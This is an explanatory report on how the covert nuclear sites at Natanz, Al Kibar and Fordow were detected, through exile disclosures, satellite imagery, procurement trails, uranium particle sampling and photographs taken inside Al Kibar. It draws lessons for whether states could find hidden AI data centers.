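# How the covert nuclear sites at Natanz, Al Kibar and Fordow were discovered, and whether hidden AI data centers could be found the same way

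## What the three sites were, and what it means to discover one

Natanz, Al Kibar and Fordow are nuclear sites that Iran and Syria built in secret in the 2000s. Natanz, in central Iran, is a uranium enrichment plant, most of it underground. Fordow is a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, was a nearly finished reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007. None of the three had begun to operate when the world learned of it. AI governance researchers have taken an interest in such cases because a government might want to hide a large computing center in a similar way, and other governments might need to find it.

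### How the plants make bomb material

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is getting the material for its core. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes designing and assembling the bomb as relatively simple. The core can be made of either plutonium or uranium with a very high share of the isotope uranium-235. Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow enrich uranium, while Syria's reactor at Al Kibar would have made plutonium.

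Isotopes are atoms of one element that differ in weight. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Power reactors typically run on fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium has about 90 percent, according to the glossary in *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight. Its operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into gas centrifuges, slim cylinders that spin about a thousand times a second. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, leaving the gas near the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235, and pipes carry that gas to the next machine. Because each centrifuge adds so little, a plant needs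 thousands of them, linked in groups of roughly 170 called cascades.

A plant that makes reactor fuel worries people because most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station. The same machines can do the rest if the operators feed their product back in. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, the plant must remove about 860 of the heavier atoms, which leaves seven in 140. To get from there to 90 percent, it has to remove only about 130 more. (Real plants lose some uranium-235 on the way, so the true numbers differ somewhat.)

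The centrifuges themselves therefore reveal little about their owner's intentions, but the size of the plant can reveal more. Natanz had room for centrifuges on an industrial scale. Iran Watch's *Natanz*, an entry in a database on Iran's weapons programs, puts the design capacity of one of the site's two main halls at about 25,000 centrifuges. Fordow had room for about 3,000. The Federation of American Scientists, cited by NTI, estimated that 3,000 machines would need 90 years to enrich one year's fuel for a standard 1,000-megawatt power reactor. A bomb needs far less enriched uranium than a power station does, so a plant too small to fuel a reactor can still be large enough to supply a bomb.

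A state can also make material for a bomb in a reactor. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei and keep the reaction going, and others are absorbed by uranium-238, which turns within days into plutonium-239. In natural uranium the reaction dies out unless something slows the neutrons down. Very pure graphite does this well, and a gas such as carbon dioxide can carry off the heat. A state with a gas-graphite reactor can therefore use natural uranium after some chemical processing, without an enrichment plant. The operators remove the fuel fairly early, before too much of the unwanted isotope plutonium-240 builds up. They then dissolve it in a separate reprocessing plant and extract the plutonium. This last step is awkward because spent fuel is hot and so radioactive that workers have to handle it remotely.

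Syria's reactor was modeled on a North Korean one at Yongbyon that produces 25 megawatts of heat. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* gives the Syrian reactor's capacity as enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. That roughly matches its size, since such a reactor yields about a gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. At 25 megawatts, it would make about seven kilograms in 300 days, and a bomb takes a few kilograms. In *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, Murphy (2026) of Reuters quotes Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), calling the type "very efficient" at producing material for weapons. Grossi also cautioned that nobody can now judge what the Syrian authorities of the time intended.

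### What a state has to report

The IAEA, a United Nations body, is the world's nuclear inspectorate. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost every state without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and agreed to let the IAEA check. Iran and Syria are parties to the treaty. These checks are called safeguards. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material, compare the layout of the buildings with what the state declared, and keep the sites under surveillance between visits.

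This is an audit of what a state declares, so it will not find a plant the state has kept hidden. Before the 1990s the IAEA did little to look for such plants. Baker recounts that the system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that Iraq came close to a weapon in spite of inspections. The shock of the Iraqi case led governments to strengthen the system, chiefly through a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol. It widens what a state must declare and makes it politically much easier for inspectors to visit suspect sites. The IAEA still has no spies of its own, so to learn of a hidden plant it depends on its own limited information and whatever national intelligence services choose to share.

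Under the IAEA's original rule, a state had to describe a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived there, and by then construction might be nearly finished. In 1992 the IAEA's governing board tightened the rule to require preliminary design information as soon as a state decides to build a facility or authorizes someone else to build one. The requirement is in the Subsidiary Arrangements, a technical document that accompanies each state's safeguards agreement, and it binds a state once that state accepts the new wording. Iran accepted it in February 2003, after Natanz had been revealed, and later claimed to have dropped it, which the IAEA disputed. A military purpose does not exempt a facility. When Syria argued that Al Kibar had been a conventional military building, the IAEA replied, according to NTI, that the safeguards agreement does not bar inspectors from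 a place simply because it may be military.

An undeclared facility is a site that its owner was required to report but did not, or a site that did not have to be reported but whose existence or purpose the owner hides. Natanz was the second kind in the summer of 2002, because the old 180-day reporting deadline had not yet passed. Hidden data centers are also the second kind, because no treaty requires states to declare them.

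### Five stages of a discovery

Suppose a state starts building a secret enrichment plant in 2010. Two years later, a customs officer abroad notices that a dairy company there has ordered vacuum pumps of a kind no dairy needs. This is the *cue*, the first information that gives someone a reason to look. In 2013 an analyst studying satellite images spots the company's trucks beside a new walled compound in the hills. This provides the *location*, but the compound's purpose is still unknown. *Identification* comes in 2014, when an engineer who works inside secretly gives the floor plan to a foreign intelligence service, which then knows what the site is for. The service keeps quiet for three years. Then a newspaper prints the story, which is *disclosure*. In 2018 inspectors wipe the walls with cotton cloths and find particles of enriched uranium. This is *confirmation*, proof that outsiders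 accept.

The customs officer, the analyst, the engineer, the newspaper and the inspectors could all claim to have discovered the plant, and each would be right about one stage. The discovery lag, the time from the start of construction until someone finds out, also depends on which stage counts as discovery. It is four years if measured to when the foreign service knows what the plant is, and seven if measured to the newspaper story. Public accounts of real cases tend to start from the disclosure, because that stage has a date and a press conference, and this can give the credit to whoever spoke publicly first.

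The stages of discovery do not always happen in the usual order, and some never happen. An owner may disclose a site, for example, before inspectors know exactly where it is. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan.

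The locations of Natanz and Fordow are now well known, but satellite images can show activity at a known nuclear site without revealing its purpose. CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that in February 2026 the IAEA, which had no access and was relying on commercial satellite images, saw activity at both sites but could not establish what it was for.

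### The sites today

| Site | Country | Type | Planned size | Year of disclosure | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Iran | Centrifuge enrichment plant, mostly underground | About 25,000 centrifuges in one of two main halls | 2002 | Wrecked by strikes in June 2025; further strikes in March 2026; no inspections since June 2025 |
| Al Kibar | Syria | Gas-graphite reactor | Plutonium for one or two weapons a year | 2007, after the Israeli strike; US evidence followed in 2008 | In ruins since September 2007; excavation under way |
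| Fordow | Iran | Centrifuge enrichment plant inside a mountain | About 3,000 centrifuges | 2009 | Heavy damage from strikes in June 2025; no inspections since |

Israel and the United States attacked both Iranian plants in June 2025. At Fordow, American bombers dropped twelve of the largest bunker-busting bombs in the US arsenal. The IAEA said at the time that it could not be certain how much damage they had done inside the enrichment halls. According to Iran International, the agency later judged from satellite images that Fordow had suffered "very significant damage" and that the underground halls at Natanz were "extensively damaged". The strikes also destroyed a smaller pilot plant above ground at Natanz.

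A second US-Israeli air campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026, and Natanz was soon a target again. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published images of the damage. They showed that two personnel entrances to the centrifuge halls and the building over the only vehicle ramp had been wrecked, according to Reuters' *Satellite imagery shows apparent attack on Iranian nuclear site, report says* (2026). Grossi had just told the IAEA's board that there was no indication of a hit on any nuclear installation, even though Natanz is one of the most closely watched sites in the world. The institute's founder, David Albright, thought Grossi had probably been working from older pictures, and a day later the IAEA confirmed the damage. Iran reported another strike on Natanz later in March, after which the IAEA said that no radiation had leaked,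 according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA says no radiation leaked from Natanz* (2026).

The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* noted in July that images from the summer showed no sign of restoration at either plant. Inspectors have still not returned. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on access. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) adds that Iran has not said what became of its stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

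The strongest evidence about Al Kibar came nineteen years after the building was destroyed. The Assad government had leveled the site after the bombing and buried what was left, and in 2011 the IAEA could say only that the building was "very likely" a reactor. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in, and excavation began. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe*, inspectors also saw 73 tons of natural uranium metal unearthed at another site, 55 tons of it in the form of fuel rods, and visited places connected with making, storing and reprocessing fuel. In September 2026 the IAEA's board closed its investigation after almost two decades. The agency's findings listed a reactor under construction that Syria should have declared, although Reuters (2026) reported that the wording on the bombed building itself remained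 "very likely".

### Why the question now comes up for AI

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of these calculations. A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and the power supply and cooling they need. In a data center for advanced AI, fast connections link many thousands of AI chips so they can work on one task.

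States that want to deter or limit a rival's AI project must be able to find the data centers it runs on. Baker imagines several governments agreeing to put every very large training run before an independent safety auditor. Each would want to know that the others were not secretly training a model elsewhere, and all of them would have more reason to cheat if they expected to escape notice. A state that threatens to attack or sabotage a data center also has to know where it is. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that damage to cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster of chips offline. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers in the Middle East that Amazon ran commercially, for customers. The same paper calls data centers "costly to conceal" but does not estimate the cost,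 and Iran and Syria were willing to spend a lot to conceal their nuclear sites.

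## Natanz: the exile group's announcement and what governments already knew

Iran disguised the construction at Natanz as a project to hold back the desert. Crews began digging around 2000, beside the old highway from Kashan to Natanz. In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), told reporters in Washington that the project was a secret nuclear site. Popular accounts usually credit the NCRI with the discovery, as does the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update* (2003). American officials have insisted ever since that they already knew about the site, and most of the published evidence supports them.

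### From the first drawings to the inspectors' visit

By the time digging started at Natanz, Iran had been trying to build centrifuges for about fifteen years. Iranian officials described this history to inspectors in August 2003, and it appears in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the second of three reports with that title that year. Iran decided on a centrifuge program in 1985 and received drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. For a decade, its engineers worked in Tehran on machines that kept crashing. In 1997 they moved to the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop, also in Tehran. According to the IAEA's November report, they learned to make all the components themselves there, and Iran decided to build at Natanz.

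The IAEA's files contained one hint of these plans. In July 2000 Iran declared a plant at Isfahan that would turn uranium ore concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges need. Iran said the enrichment would happen abroad.

American knowledge of the site is harder to reconstruct. The main account is a December 23, 2002 article by Mark Hibbs, a reporter for the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel*, which the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). Hibbs wrote that analysts at American intelligence agencies and national laboratories had grown increasingly suspicious for about a year that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. They relied partly on high-resolution reconnaissance images, which were supported by information about Iran's purchases. Hibbs's sources said the IAEA received some of the American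 findings, including the site's exact coordinates, about six months before the article. A handful of IAEA staff in Vienna then studied the site using commercial satellite photographs.

The NCRI, the political wing of the Mojahedin-e Khalq (MEK), held its press conference on August 14, 2002. The MEK is an Iranian opposition movement that the United States listed at the time as a terrorist organization. The NCRI's American representative, Alireza Jafarzadeh, said the site was across from the village of Deh-Zireh, 40 kilometers southeast of Kashan (Jafarzadeh 2002, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*). Two construction companies had started work there two years earlier. Jafarzadeh also named a front company, Kala-Electric, and gave the street address of its Tehran office.

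A month later Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, asked the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization whether Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz. The IAEA's June report traces the question to media reports in August and does not mention American intelligence. If Hibbs's dates are right, the agency had already had the coordinates for about two months when those reports appeared. The IAEA may have found it easier to raise media reports with Iran than information a member state had given it in confidence.

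Iran agreed to an inspection visit in October and then put it off twice. While ElBaradei waited, the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images of the site on December 12. ElBaradei visited Natanz on February 21, 2003, when Iran declared two plants there for the first time. One was a pilot plant, where workers had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings. The other was a commercial plant, still under construction, for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

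### Who knew first

Lewis has argued more than once that the NCRI did not discover Natanz. *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007) makes two main points: that the United States suspected the site and briefed the IAEA before the NCRI's press conference, and that the NCRI then got the site's purpose wrong.

The evidence for the earlier briefing is good but not conclusive. Hibbs published within months of the events, and ElBaradei, who had no obvious reason to make American intelligence look good, confirmed the six-month figure to the Associated Press that December. But the figure was only "about" six months, and six months before the article was late June, just seven weeks before the press conference. If Hibbs's sources and ElBaradei both overstated the interval by two months, the briefing came after the press conference.

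Other American statements also suggest that the government already knew, but the speakers had reputations to protect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq*, David Kay, who had led the CIA's search for weapons in Iraq, said in January 2004 that revelations about Iran had surprised the agency. George Tenet, the CIA's director, replied a week later in a speech now at the National Security Archive that this was "flat wrong", but said he could not go into detail. In 2005 current and former officials told *Newsweek* that policymakers had already received all the MEK's major public claims in classified form from other sources. Neither Tenet nor these officials produced documents to support what they said.

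The NCRI did misread the site, but the mistake was smaller than it sounds. In his prepared remarks, Jafarzadeh did not say what Natanz would make. Reporters at the event heard that it was a "nuclear fuel production plant and research lab", according to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002). In December the NCRI's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) again described a site for producing nuclear fuel. The Institute and Lewis both took this to mean a fuel fabrication plant, which presses enriched uranium into pellets and loads them into rods. Such a plant cannot enrich uranium, so it is much less useful to a bomb program. But enrichment is also a step in making reactor fuel, so the NCRI's description could cover an enrichment plant too.

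The group got the location and a good deal else right. The December paper, dated eleven days before the Institute released its images, described two halls of about 2.5 hectares each, eight meters underground and behind 2.5 meters of concrete. The Institute later measured the halls at about 3.2 hectares, and American officials told reporters that the walls were more than two meters thick. Kala-Electric also turned out to matter, because inspectors found the first proof of undeclared enrichment at its workshop. Above all, the NCRI told the public about the site, which no government had done. In EU Reporter (2022), the NCRI's American representative counts more than 100 revelations about Iran's nuclear program, though some of the group's later claims did not hold up.

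Nobody has established where the NCRI got its information. There are three accounts.

- The NCRI credited its own research and the MEK's network inside Iran, and told reporters that it had sources in the government. The August remarks contain the sort of detail that such people would know. They describe a row between the Atomic Energy Organization and the local governor's office, which had received no information about the project, and a visiting deputy governor general who could not get into the site. A satellite would not have picked up either.
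- The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* calls it "widely believed" that Israeli intelligence supplied the evidence. It names no source for this.
- Lewis thinks that someone leaked the American findings to the group. The timing fits, but Lewis offers no direct evidence.

The exile group's vagueness about fuel does not fit well with a leak from Washington, where analysts already suspected enrichment. It would fit a source involved in the construction, who knew the halls but had never seen the centrifuges. That source could still have been working for a foreign intelligence service.

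### From a village name to two large halls

The Institute started from the NCRI's description, which gave a highway, a village and a distance from Kashan but no coordinates. Its analysts searched the archive of Digital Globe, a company that sold satellite images, and found a picture of the area taken on September 16, 2002. The timing helped them a great deal, because builders of a shallow underground plant usually dig a pit, put up the building inside it and then cover the roof with earth. Until the roof is covered, satellites can photograph the walls. Lewis notes that the American briefing of the IAEA also came at the best moment to buy incriminating pictures.

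In their first analysis, *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, Albright and Hinderstein (2002) judged that the site was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant. They thought it could be an enrichment plant and that, if so, gas centrifuges were the most likely method, given the nature of the buildings. According to Lewis, Corey Hinderstein was the first to say so publicly, on CNN. The two analysts had the picture, but they also cited "confidential sources", so people who already knew what the site was may have steered them toward that conclusion.

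*The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) gave the measurements three months later, along with a second picture, taken in February 2003. The two largest structures were each about 190 by 170 meters, and a smaller building between them would provide services. A road ran down to the construction in September, and by February most of it was underground. The shape of the vehicle entrance would protect the plant from a direct hit by a bomb. Six large buildings with almost no openings in their roofs stood nearby, inside a security fence. The analysts thought these were for centrifuge assembly and the pilot plant.

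The depth, thick walls and earth cover show that Iran expected an air attack and thought the contents worth protecting, but the same would be true of a command bunker or a missile store. The floor area is better evidence for centrifuges, because a plant that links thousands of small machines needs very large halls. Gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, also needs a lot of floor space, but it uses so much electricity that a diffusion plant would have had a large power supply and cooling equipment beside it.

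The analysts also estimated the plant's capacity from its floor area. The two halls together covered a little over 60,000 square meters, enough for about 50,000 centrifuges at roughly one square meter each, with some space left over. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express how much isotope separation a plant does. At up to 5 SWU per machine per year, Natanz could reach 250,000 SWU a year. Iran had announced plans for 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power, which would need about 600,000 SWU a year. Making enough highly enriched uranium for three bombs a year would take about 10,000 SWU, or 4 percent of the plant's capacity.

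Press reports at the time put the plant at only 5,000 centrifuges. Iran's own figure, more than 50,000, was close to the Institute's estimate. This match is limited support for the method, because Iran gave the IAEA its figure in February, before the Institute published in March, and the Institute also used sources other than the images.

The images could not show what Iran meant to do with the plant. In December 2002 the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, cited the buried structures and concluded that Iran had probably never intended to declare the site as part of a peaceful program, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Natanz Facility* (2003). Albright and Hinderstein thought the size of those buried halls supported Iran's claim to be making reactor fuel, since a weapons program would need far less. They added that Iran could still divert a small part of the output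 or build a second, smaller plant elsewhere. They also could not tell what many of the smaller buildings were for. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002) concluded, a few days after the images came out, that only an inspection on the ground could determine the site's purpose.

### What Iran's purchases gave away

A pit in the desert is much easier to interpret if the analyst already knows that its owner is trying to build centrifuges. Iran's attempted purchases gave Western intelligence services reason to think it was. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Iran repeatedly tried to buy balancing machines and monitoring equipment from European countries in the early 1990s. A balancing machine checks that a rotor spins without wobbling, which is important because a centrifuge can tear itself apart if the weight is slightly uneven.

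Iran also bought parts of the centrifuges themselves. It told the IAEA that it had obtained about 2,000 components and some partly assembled units before 1997, through foreign intermediaries or directly. IAEA experts who saw the machines at Natanz recognized "an early European design", which had come by way of Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco in the 1970s, taken centrifuge designs home and built Pakistan's enrichment program on them. He then sold drawings and parts through a network of dealers and workshops to countries including Iran, Libya and North Korea.

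In the 2004 speech, Tenet said that American spies had penetrated this network over several years, and that the CIA and British intelligence had mapped its front companies, finances, scientists and factories on three continents. The two services used what they learned to stop a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The journalist Ron Suskind, whose book Lewis cites, reported that American intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers. Lewis thinks the recruitment explains why Washington had been reluctant to say how it knew about Iran's program, since doing so would have exposed a spy.

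A supplier inside the network would know what Iran had ordered and who had paid for it, but not necessarily where Iran planned to install it. Iran bought through front companies to keep the Atomic Energy Organization's name off the purchases. According to the NCRI, the Atomic Energy Organization began setting up these companies around 1997, and officials of one, Kala-Electric, traveled to China and India in 2001. An investigator who traced an invoice made out to Kala-Electric would have found an office in Tehran, some 200 miles from the halls. Iran also made centrifuge parts at a number of sites, so someone who followed a truck from the port might have ended up at a workshop instead of Natanz. The concrete and steel for the halls were ordinary building materials that Iran could buy at home.

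Purchases can also mislead. The journalist Gareth Porter writes that officials in the first Bush administration saw "a suspicious procurement pattern" in Iran, apparently in telexes from Sharif University in Tehran. In 2007 and 2008, Iran gave the IAEA documents showing that a professor had bought the items for several of the university's departments. Inspectors found the equipment in use there.

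### Uranium particles at Natanz and Kalaye Electric

Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air, so wherever people handle it, small leaks leave invisible particles of a uranium compound on floors, walls and machinery. These particles are very hard to remove completely. In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes surfaces with a clean cotton cloth, seals the cloth in a bag and sends it to a laboratory. Technicians there measure the proportion of uranium-235 in individual particles. Anything above the natural 0.7 percent comes from uranium that someone has enriched. Measuring particles one at a time also lets the technicians tell whether the dust has several origins, which an average over the whole cloth would hide.

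Between March and June 2003, before Iran brought any declared uranium into the pilot plant at Natanz, inspectors took baseline samples from many points in the plant so that they could recognize later changes. They expected to find nothing, but samples from the plant's chemical traps, which catch uranium in the waste gas, contained particles of highly enriched uranium. The agency gave Iran the results on June 11. Further analysis found two types of highly enriched uranium, and the dust on one centrifuge casing differed from the dust on another. The inspectors asked Iran whether the casings had been made in different ways or places.

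In August Iran answered that the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. An IAEA spokesman cautioned against "jumping to conclusions", according to PBS (2003), and the agency set out to test each possible explanation. Iran's answer was plausible, but it meant admitting to foreign suppliers, when in February Iran had described its program as homegrown and based on published sources. The IAEA asked Iran for a list of the parts and where they came from.

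The Kalaye Electric workshop produced more damaging evidence. Iran had said in February that the workshop made centrifuge components and that no one had ever used nuclear material there. When inspectors visited in March, Iran kept them out of one building, saying it was a storeroom and no keys were available. Iran did not allow sampling until August. By then it had substantially altered the premises, which it said it was converting into a laboratory. The samples still contained particles of both low and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared.

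The IAEA had other reasons to doubt Iran's story. Its centrifuge experts had concluded that no one could reach the level of technology at Natanz without testing machines on uranium hexafluoride. Inspectors had also noticed that 1.9 kilograms of the gas was missing from a consignment Iran had imported in 1991. Iran blamed leaking cylinder valves and the summer heat. In October it admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric between 1999 and 2002, and had enriched uranium to 1.2 percent. The centrifuges from the workshop, which Iran had described as scrapped, turned up in storage elsewhere in Tehran.

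This admission established a clear breach of Iran's safeguards agreement, because Iran had tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium. The Arms Control Association pointed out at the time that building Natanz in secret had not been a breach.

Iran had lied about the tests at Kalaye Electric, but those tests had enriched uranium to only 1.2 percent and could not account for the highly enriched particles. The particles' origin was still unresolved when the IAEA reported in November 2003. In 2005 Pakistan let the agency examine some of its own centrifuge components. The agency compared the particles and concluded that, on balance, the results supported Iran's explanation that most of the highly enriched uranium had come from imported parts, though they did not explain all of the contamination.

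### Which evidence did what

The five stages happened twice at Natanz, once among governments and once in public. The American dates below depend largely on Hibbs.

| Stage | Among governments | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Purchases and sources in the Khan network showed that Iran wanted centrifuges; what first drew attention to Natanz is unknown | NCRI press conference, August 14, 2002 |
| Location | Reconnaissance images, by about the end of 2001 | The NCRI's road and village, then a commercial image from September 2002 |
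| Identification | Images read together with procurement data, by mid-2002 | Albright and Hinderstein, December 2002, using images and confidential sources |
| Disclosure | US findings reach the IAEA, about June 2002 | NCRI press conference, August 14, 2002 |
| Confirmation | Iran's declaration and the IAEA visit, February 2003 | The same visit; particles from Kalaye Electric then proved undeclared enrichment work |

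If construction began in 2000, the United States took one to two years to discover the site, and the public learned of it after about two years. Iran had not yet installed any centrifuges in the underground halls. The United States began to suspect the site only about eight months before the press conference, and in that time it appears to have told the IAEA but not the public. It is impossible to say how long it would have kept quiet without the NCRI.

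## Al Kibar: a disguised reactor identified from photographs taken inside

Al Kibar stayed secret far longer than Natanz, which the United States located within about two years of the first digging. *The Attack on Syria's al-Kibar Nuclear Facility* (Gartenstein-Ross and Goodman, 2009) reports that the IAEA used satellite images to date the start of construction to between April 26 and August 4, 2001. No outside intelligence service appears to have recognized the building as a reactor until March 2007. Israel bombed it that September, when American officials thought it was weeks or months from starting up.

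Israelis still disagree about whether to call this a failure. One former intelligence chief, interviewed for Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*, compared it to missing the surprise attack that began the October 1973 war. Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, and David Siman-Tov reject the word "failure" in INSS's *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, because Israel found the reactor before it started operating. But the margin was thin, since more than nine-tenths of the time between groundbreaking and the raid had passed by March 2007.

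The five stages of discovery stretched over 25 years.

| Stage | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | 2001 to 2005 | Contacts between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians, then signs of a joint project in eastern Syria |
| Location | 2004, or 2005–06 | American satellite images |
| Identification | March and April 2007 | Photographs from inside the building |
| Disclosure | April 2008 | An American briefing, after six months of leaks and a commercial satellite image |
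| Confirmation | 2008 to 2026 | Uranium particles and the layout of the water pipes, then the buried cooling system and the fuel |

### A large building with no obvious purpose

The search that found Al Kibar began with evidence of contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and high-level Syrians. American intelligence officials learned of these contacts in 2001, according to the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), and older reports then showed that they had probably begun around 1997. By 2003 analysts judged from who was taking part that the cooperation was probably nuclear, but they did not know where it was happening. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region. They searched satellite images of the region and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates.

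Michael Hayden, the CIA's director at the time, has dated the first sighting to 2004. According to his notes, which Ynet cites, American imagery analysts marked the site as "enigmatic" that year. Also in 2004, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, picked up transmissions from the area to North Korea in a code that the CIA could not break. But the officials at the briefing said that they first saw the building after the 2005 tip. Perhaps an analyst logged it in 2004 and nobody connected it with North Korea until later. By either account, the Americans had the building on file for at least a year without knowing what it was for, and Hayden said it looked like a Walmart from the air.

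Analysts studying Natanz had been lucky to get a picture of an open pit. When the Americans went back through their archive for images of Al Kibar, the only high-quality one showed a building whose exterior was already complete.

### What Syria hid, and how

North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, the model for Syria's, is easy to recognize by the raised central section of its roof, the tall thin stack against the building, and the squat cooling tower nearby. None of these features was visible at Al Kibar.

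Syria finished the reactor hall first and then added thin outer walls and a light false roof, which turned the stepped outline into a plain box. Much of the reactor was also below ground. The Institute for Science and International Security, whose analysts had talked to American officials, concluded that what looked like a small, shallow building had chambers tens of meters deep under it. The Washington Post reported this in an article quoted in the Military.com post *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts*. Syria also buried the electrical lines in trenches. The building stood in a canyon, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor.

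A cooling tower is the usual sign that a reactor is getting rid of its heat. Syria avoided building one by drawing water from the Euphrates and returning it through underground pipes. A stack was harder to do without, because the one at Yongbyon vents slightly radioactive carbon dioxide high above the ground. American experts thought that Syria had put the air intakes behind louvers along one wall and planned to push a pipe or small stack through the false roof only once the reactor was running.

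The disguise hid how far construction had advanced as well as the reactor's purpose. The missing stack misled at least one specialist. In *Syria's Short Stack*, Acton (2008), a physicist who works on nuclear policy, admits he had argued that a reactor without a stack could not be close to completion.

Syria also left out security. Kelley (2015), in *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site*, found no perimeter fence in the satellite images and no major checkpoint on either road. An analyst who sees a fence in empty desert can infer that it surrounds something valuable, so leaving it out is useful camouflage. Oleson (2019), in *The Destruction of Al-Kibar*, adds that Syria made the reactor look like an old Ottoman fort, with rubble and wandering animals around it, and put no anti-aircraft missiles nearby. Gartenstein-Ross and Goodman, however, write that a Russian-made missile system did protect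 the site. After the raid, Bashar al-Assad cited the lack of protection to argue Syria's innocence. He told the BBC that the site was military but had no "protection, any air defence", according to Al-Bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026).

The secrecy extended to the staff. General Muhammad Suleiman, an adviser to Assad, ran the project through an organization outside the normal chain of command. He assumed that Israel was listening to Syrian communications, so he sent sensitive messages on paper, in wax-sealed envelopes, by motorcycle courier. Syria's chief of staff did not know about the reactor and thought the Israelis had bombed the wrong address. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) reports an August 2026 interview with the broadcaster Al Sharq, in which a former director at Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre said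 that staff visited the site for specific technical jobs and learned nothing outside their own fields. Most of the people who worked on the reactor therefore could not have exposed it, but a few senior people still knew everything.

Syria was less able to hide its dealings abroad. According to the American briefing, North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria in 2002 and looking for a component of a gas-cooled reactor. The IAEA later asked Syria about purchases of pumps, graphite and barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation. Syria's atomic energy commission had bought large quantities of barite between 2002 and 2006. It said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. The commission stopped the deliveries after the raid. These details are in the IAEA's *Implementation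 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011).

As at Natanz, the purchases did not show where the site was. Lewis wondered in *Hayden on Al Kibar* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008) whether the North Koreans had done the project more harm than good, since they drew attention to it and Syria might have found their help more discreetly elsewhere.

### The photographs

In April 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's Mossad, brought color copies of photographs taken at Al Kibar to Hayden's office. Hayden acknowledged in a 2008 speech that a foreign partner was the first to identify the building as a reactor.

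The photographs were hard to explain as anything but a reactor. One showed the top of the reactor vessel before workers poured the concrete, with vertical tubes for control rods and fuel arranged much like those at Yongbyon. Another showed the vessel's steel liner, wrapped in small pipes that would carry water to protect the concrete from heat and radiation. The IAEA later used the photographs, along with other information, to estimate that the core had 843 fuel channels.

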